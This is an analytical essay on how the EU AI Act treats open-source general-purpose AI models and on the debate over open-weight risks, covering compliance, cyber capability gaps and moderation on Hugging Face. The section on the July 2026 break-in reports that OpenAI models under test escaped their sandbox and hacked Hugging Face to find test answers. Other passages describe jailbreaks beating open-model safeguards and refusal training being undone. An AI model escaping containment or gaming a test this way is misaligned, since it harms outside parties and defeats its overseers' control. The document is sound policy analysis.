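The duties for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Two days later, researchers at Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation published a guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues, 2025). A developer can work through the rules in four steps.

1. **Is it a GPAI model?** The Commission's guidelines use a rough test: training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the model generates language, or images or video from text. A chess model is outside the rules however much computing it took.
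2. **Is the developer a provider?** The rules cover those who supply a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Models built solely for scientific research are outside the Act. How far "commercial activity" reaches is still uncertain for free releases.
3. **Does the release count as open source?** The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must publish the weights and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The developer also may not charge for it, require users to buy support, or collect personal data in return for access.
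4. **Does the model pose systemic risk?** The Act presumes so above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model. An open licence then brings no relief.

The result for a provider is:

| Duty | Open GPAI model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
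| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The copyright policy and the data summary are still required for open models because publishing weights reveals little about what went into them (Recital 104). Systemic-risk models are excluded from the exemption because transparency does not make a dangerous model safe (Recital 104). Developers may also find it harder to put safeguards in place once a model is released (Recital 112).

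### A small laboratory fine-tunes a model

Suppose a small laboratory fine-tunes an open model on 2 billion tokens of Basque news. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations and the fine-tuning about 9.6 × 10¹⁹.

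Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Here that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, 2,500 times what the laboratory used. If the original developer had not disclosed its compute, the threshold would be a third of 10²³, still about 350 times what the laboratory used. The laboratory therefore has no obligations under the GPAI rules, not even to provide a data summary. If it puts the model into a public chatbot, separate transparency rules require it to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI.

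The laboratory would become a provider only if it trained on more than 5 trillion tokens. If it published the model free of charge under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, it would owe only a copyright policy and a summary of the data it had added. It would also owe the other GPAI duties if it charged a fee or used a research-only licence. Starting from a Llama model might have the same effect, because Meta's licence terms carry over to models built on Llama, and Osborne and colleagues list Llama 3-8B among the models that do not qualify.

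Much of the Hub consists of small modifications like this one, so the GPAI rules will do little to fill the gaps in most model cards.

### The Code of Practice and systemic risk

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that went through three drafts before its release in July 2025. Hugging Face commented on the first draft in November 2024 and sent a separate submission in December on the draft's treatment of systemic risks. In January 2025 it commented on the second draft for two working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the other on assessing systemic risk. It commented on the third draft in March.

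The extra submission on systemic risk was warranted because open models get no exemption from that part of the rules. The final Code has ten commitments on safety and security. Osborne and colleagues list API limits and restricting access to vetted users among the possible safeguards, but a developer cannot apply either to a model that anyone can download. Developers can still filter the training data or train a model to refuse requests before releasing it openly, although users can undo some refusal training.

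The Code allows for differences in risk and resources, with simpler procedures for small companies. A developer above the compute threshold can try to convince the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. Osborne and colleagues suggest this route for very large models built mainly for research. In August 2025, they knew of no open-source model in the systemic-risk class. That may well have changed, because the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about three months.

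### Lighter duties and partial openness

A team can promote documentation and still oppose a particular requirement to produce it. EleutherAI spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity, so it is unclear who would have kept its records for a decade. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act*, from December 2024, reassured developers that many of the practices the Act requires were already common in open source. That is fair for model cards and licences, but it sounds optimistic given the evidence on how datasets and limitations are documented.

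The team's position on energy is harder to defend. The coalition argued that only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately measure a training run's energy use, yet BigCode had published an estimate for StarCoder simply by multiplying chip-hours by average power. Hugging Face itself later asked the White House for federal standards on measuring energy use. Open GPAI providers no longer have to document energy use, and developers rarely volunteer the information, so the exemption probably means less of it is published.

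Critics also say the exemption rewards partial openness. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes "open-washing", in which a company takes the legal benefits of open source while withholding parts of the model or its documentation. It also cites the complaint that the Act never properly defined a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 addressed much of this by requiring all four freedoms and ruling out most restrictions on use.

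Under the EU AI Act, a developer that releases an open-weight model with a general data summary gets the same relief as AI2 does for its fully open OLMo. The summary can be quite thin, since providers need only describe private datasets in general terms. Hugging Face's coalition had set a higher standard in 2023, when it defined meaningful transparency as covering where the data came from, what they contained and how developers had processed them.

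The team answers that the exemption removes duties which Osborne and colleagues call "redundant or impractical for openly shared models", and that outsiders can examine an open model themselves. Outsiders can read the architecture from the published files, but they can't examine the training process or the developer's unpublished tests. Impracticality is a good reason to excuse volunteers, but the exemption has no size limit, so a company as large as Alibaba can use it too.

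BigScience's BLOOM and BigCode's first model, SantaCoder, came with "responsible AI" licences, and SantaCoder's licence forbids uses such as generating malware. Under the licence condition, the guidelines allow such restrictions only if they are specific, proportionate and aimed at serious risks to safety or rights. Chae and colleagues want more developers to write limits on use into their licences, because Apache 2.0 and similar licences leave little legal room for them. A developer who takes that advice may lose the exemption if the limits are too broad.

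### Enforcement up to December 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine GPAI providers that break these rules. Many had been slow to comply. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found five training-data summaries, none from a major provider. Hugging Face had published one for its small model, SmolLM3, which the 2025 guide offers as an example. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), on a European open model, describes data sources and filtering with the Act's requirement in mind. One of those sources is The Stack, so BigCode's work on licences now helps another developer account for its data.

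The EU AI Act rarely comes up on the Hub. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications and found 1,394 that referred to it, or 0.033%. In most of these, the owners claimed compliance or passed responsibility to users without explaining how anyone had complied. One owner claimed exemption by treating the 10²³ guideline as part of the Act. Users alleged violations in only 15 discussions, ten of which were started by one person.

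These numbers do not measure lawbreaking, because a developer can comply without naming the Act and most models on the Hub probably carry no GPAI duties. They do suggest that guides have reached few developers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose that Hugging Face check repositories automatically and offer templates, which would suit a company that already argues for better documentation. The law has also worked against openness. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 told users that they had retired both models, partly to prepare for the Act.

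The enforcement news in autumn 2026 concerned closed models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum on its enforcement work.

Legislators have amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release of 16 June, announced Parliament's approval, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's on 29 June. The package postpones the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. According to *EU AI Act implementation*, a November summary by the research project ALFIE, it also simplifies duties for smaller organisations and extends the ban on harmful uses to sexual deepfakes made without consent. The extended ban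 matters to Hugging Face because it has hosted Spaces that undressed women in photographs.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments more cosmetic than real. That seems accurate for open GPAI models, since Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, writing after the amendments, still describe exempt providers as having to maintain a copyright policy and publish a data summary. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish that summary.

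## The case that open weights are dangerous, and Hugging Face's answers

EU legislators denied the most capable models the open-source exemption because of the risks those models pose, and critics of open weights share that concern. Most critics worry about the few models that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and don't object to the small models that fill the Hub.

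### The critics' argument

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues gave an early full statement of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They agreed that open source had served software well, but expected that some models would soon be capable enough that the risks of publishing their weights could outweigh the benefits. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards or train it further for a harmful purpose. Maintainers of ordinary software can issue a fix for a flaw, which users have good reason to install, but a criminal with a copy of a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risks first, widen access in stages, and look for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

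In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the same problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor all use of the model or withdraw it. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI also sees benefits in open models, and some of its safety research depends on them.

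Critics add that the public has little time to prepare, because within months anyone will be able to download models with abilities that only closed models have today.

Companies that sell closed models also make this argument, and they would gain from restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those warning of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. AISI sells no models, so there is less reason to suspect its account of commercial bias.

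### Bans, tests and export controls

The question became urgent in Washington in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. The proposals under discussion differ a great deal:

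| Proposal | What it would do | Where the parties stand |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket ban | Prohibit open-weight models as a category | Anthropic, Nvidia and Hugging Face oppose it |
| Action against Chinese laboratories | Impose sanctions, or make US companies get a licence to use the models | US officials have considered both |
| Compute threshold | Add duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Hugging Face objects to relying on a single number |
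| Mandatory testing | Check capable models for dangerous abilities before release | Anthropic supports it for open and closed models |
| Chip export controls | Slow the training of powerful models in China | Anthropic supports them |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) described how much the two companies agreed on. In an Anthropic statement published the same month, chief executive Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

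Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Hugging Face and Nvidia signed, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but it argues against prohibition. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI.

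Amodei and Hugging Face disagree mainly about testing. Amodei wants tests to determine whether a model is too risky to release. In its 2024 response to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, Hugging Face said that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for this. It proposed that developers start by voluntarily reporting the tests they have run, provided others can repeat those tests. If failing a mandatory test kept a developer from publishing a model's weights, the requirement would amount to a ban on that one model. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

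### Marginal risk

Hugging Face's main answer to the critics is that officials should consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Its NTIA response cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it. Applied to cyberattacks, they run as follows:

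1. Identify the threat, such as criminals using a model to find flaws in software.
2. Work out the existing risk, meaning what those criminals can already do without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as software updates and network monitoring.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

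Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. When they applied the framework, they judged the marginal risk low for models used to find software flaws, but considerable for image generators used to make sexual pictures of real people.

The framework guards against the common mistake of counting information as a new danger when anyone could already find it with a search engine. But its results depend on the baseline. Each open model may be able to do only a little more than the previous one, but these small increases can add up to a large one over many releases.

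Hugging Face gave NTIA three conditions under which any model, open or closed, makes a risk worse: it opens a new line of attack, it makes attacks cheaper, and the attackers could not build a specialised model themselves. Open weights can then be riskier than a hosted model if three more conditions hold:

- The attacker needs to fine-tune the model in ways the API does not allow.
- Software can easily recognise malicious content.
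- The safeguards withstand basic evasion, such as jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers something it should refuse.

The last two conditions matter to whether open weights are dangerous because the comparison is with hosted models, and hosting protects people only if the host's filters work.

In 2024 the team had good reason to doubt the filters, because researchers had published jailbreaks that worked on both open and hosted models. The third condition holds much better in 2026, at least for cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes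 Claude, so their comparison needs outside confirmation. There is already some outside confirmation that open models' safeguards are weak. AISI reported that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models, and The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work in a joint British and American evaluation.

Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, which according to Baptista and Chen included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

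The second condition holds in part. In July 2026, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems because the providers' filters detected attack material but could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The refusals are evidence against the team's earlier doubts, since they show that hosted safeguards can block requests. The incident did not test whether the filters are robust, because Hugging Face's staff were not disguising their requests as a criminal would.

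The first condition fails because attackers have little need to fine-tune models that barely refuse anything, but that reason should worry Hugging Face. The condition made sense when people mainly feared that someone would retrain a harmless model, but it doesn't cover a model that is already capable and compliant when released.

Open models can also cost less to use. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The team's remark that hostile states do not need open weights, because they would rather build their own models, is still reasonable, but few criminals could train a comparable model themselves. By the team's own reasoning, open weights now add a real risk in cybersecurity.

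There is less evidence of actual attacks. The security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). However, an open-source agent is a program that directs a model, and that model may be open or closed.

### How long defenders have

Hugging Face told NTIA that closed development can leave society with less time to adapt. A company that develops a product in private and then releases it to millions of people can disrupt schools, for example, before anyone has prepared, while an open project lets outsiders question its design early. This is a fair point about chatbots and homework, but for cyberattacks, the time that matters is between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open one. During that time, defenders can use the closed model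 to find and fix software flaws while its provider tries to keep criminals out.

AISI estimated this period by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well as a new open one. It gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran the model on simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

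The networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show what the models could do against a well-protected company. AISI also considers the seven-month figure weaker than the four-month one because it is based on fewer tests.

In October the research group Epoch AI published a similar estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI used a different index and a newer model, so its estimate doesn't show that the gap widened after July.

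When the leading models improve quickly, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap on some tests. In Z.ai's own results, reported by Axios, it scored 84.5% at finding known flaws and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more difficulty with attacks that have many stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, which was still Irregular's best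 result for an open model.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which researchers took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and gave them to GLM-5.3. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

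An open-weight developer can also give defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. This is a short version of the staged release that Irene Solaiman described in 2023. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws, but probably not enough for many organisations to install the fixes.

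### Sexual images and moderation on the Hub

When NTIA asked which risks were most severe, Hugging Face put non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent) first, because the technology is new and easy to scale, openness makes an unusually large difference, and the harm is severe. The models behind the most pressing harms are far too small for the proposed compute thresholds to cover, and groups with moderate resources could train them from scratch. A law aimed only at the most powerful models would therefore not help people who already suffer this abuse.

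The team proposed to deal with this through moderation. It compared models built for abuse to malware and said a platform can attach warnings to a model, restrict access to it or remove it. It told NTIA, for example, that Hugging Face had acted against GPT-4chan, which was prone to produce harassing text, and against models trained to reproduce a person's voice or likeness without consent.

In July 2025, sixteen months after that response, the technology news site 404 Media reported that the Hub was hosting more than 5,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. The models had previously been on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, which had banned them that May under pressure from payment companies. Likeness models can have innocent uses, and the count does not measure how many people had used them for sexual images. Even so, the team had said that the company acts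 against models of real people made without their consent. The undressing Spaces that AI Forensics found suggest that enforcement was still weak a year later.

The move from Civitai to the Hub also illustrates the critics' point about recall. Civitai could remove the models from its own site, but users still had copies and only needed somewhere else to upload them. The same could happen if Hugging Face removed them, perhaps through peer-to-peer file sharing, where the team admits that removals often depend on other channels. Moderation is still worth doing because fewer people will use a model that is hard to find, but it has to be continuous, and the company with the most popular platform has to do much of it.

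Hugging Face added that hosted models can be just as harmful, with little recourse for victims. Its example was a fake recording of President Biden's voice made with a service from ElevenLabs. It cited a news report that ElevenLabs had banned the account blamed for the recording, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

### The break-in of July 2026

The team's argument that defenders need open models was tested in practice in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces.

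Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking problems, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis itself sent none of the attacker's data, or the credentials it referred to, outside the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model only after trying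 others.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in a statement published by OpenAI that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." He called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, and said that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

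Defenders had another option in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models for defensive work. Hugging Face joined it after the break-in. If it had enrolled earlier, OpenAI's models might not have refused. But a small company may not think to apply until it is under attack, when waiting for approval would do it serious harm. Trusted access would also have meant sending the attacker's data and the stolen credentials to OpenAI, an outside company whose models had carried out the attack.

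The incident is good evidence that some defenders need a model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence that every model should be downloadable, since GLM-5.2 was enough for the job and trailed the best closed models by months. The break-in also shows that keeping weights private does not by itself keep a model under control. But OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and barred its researchers from using it, which no developer could do with published weights.

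Two members of Congress cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their AI systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It would face the same problem, because a developer cannot throttle copies on other people's computers.

The open letter of July 2026 generalised from cybersecurity, arguing that open models broaden defences and let many teams find and fix weaknesses. Amodei doubts that this holds in biology. In a statement published by Anthropic, he worries that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. If so, giving both sides the same model would help the attacker more. Hugging Face had told NTIA, citing work on protein design, that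 openness and security can often be reconciled. It also said that existing controls on information should apply where the stakes are highest. AISI warns that the results of its cyber tests support no conclusions about other abilities, so they cannot settle this disagreement.
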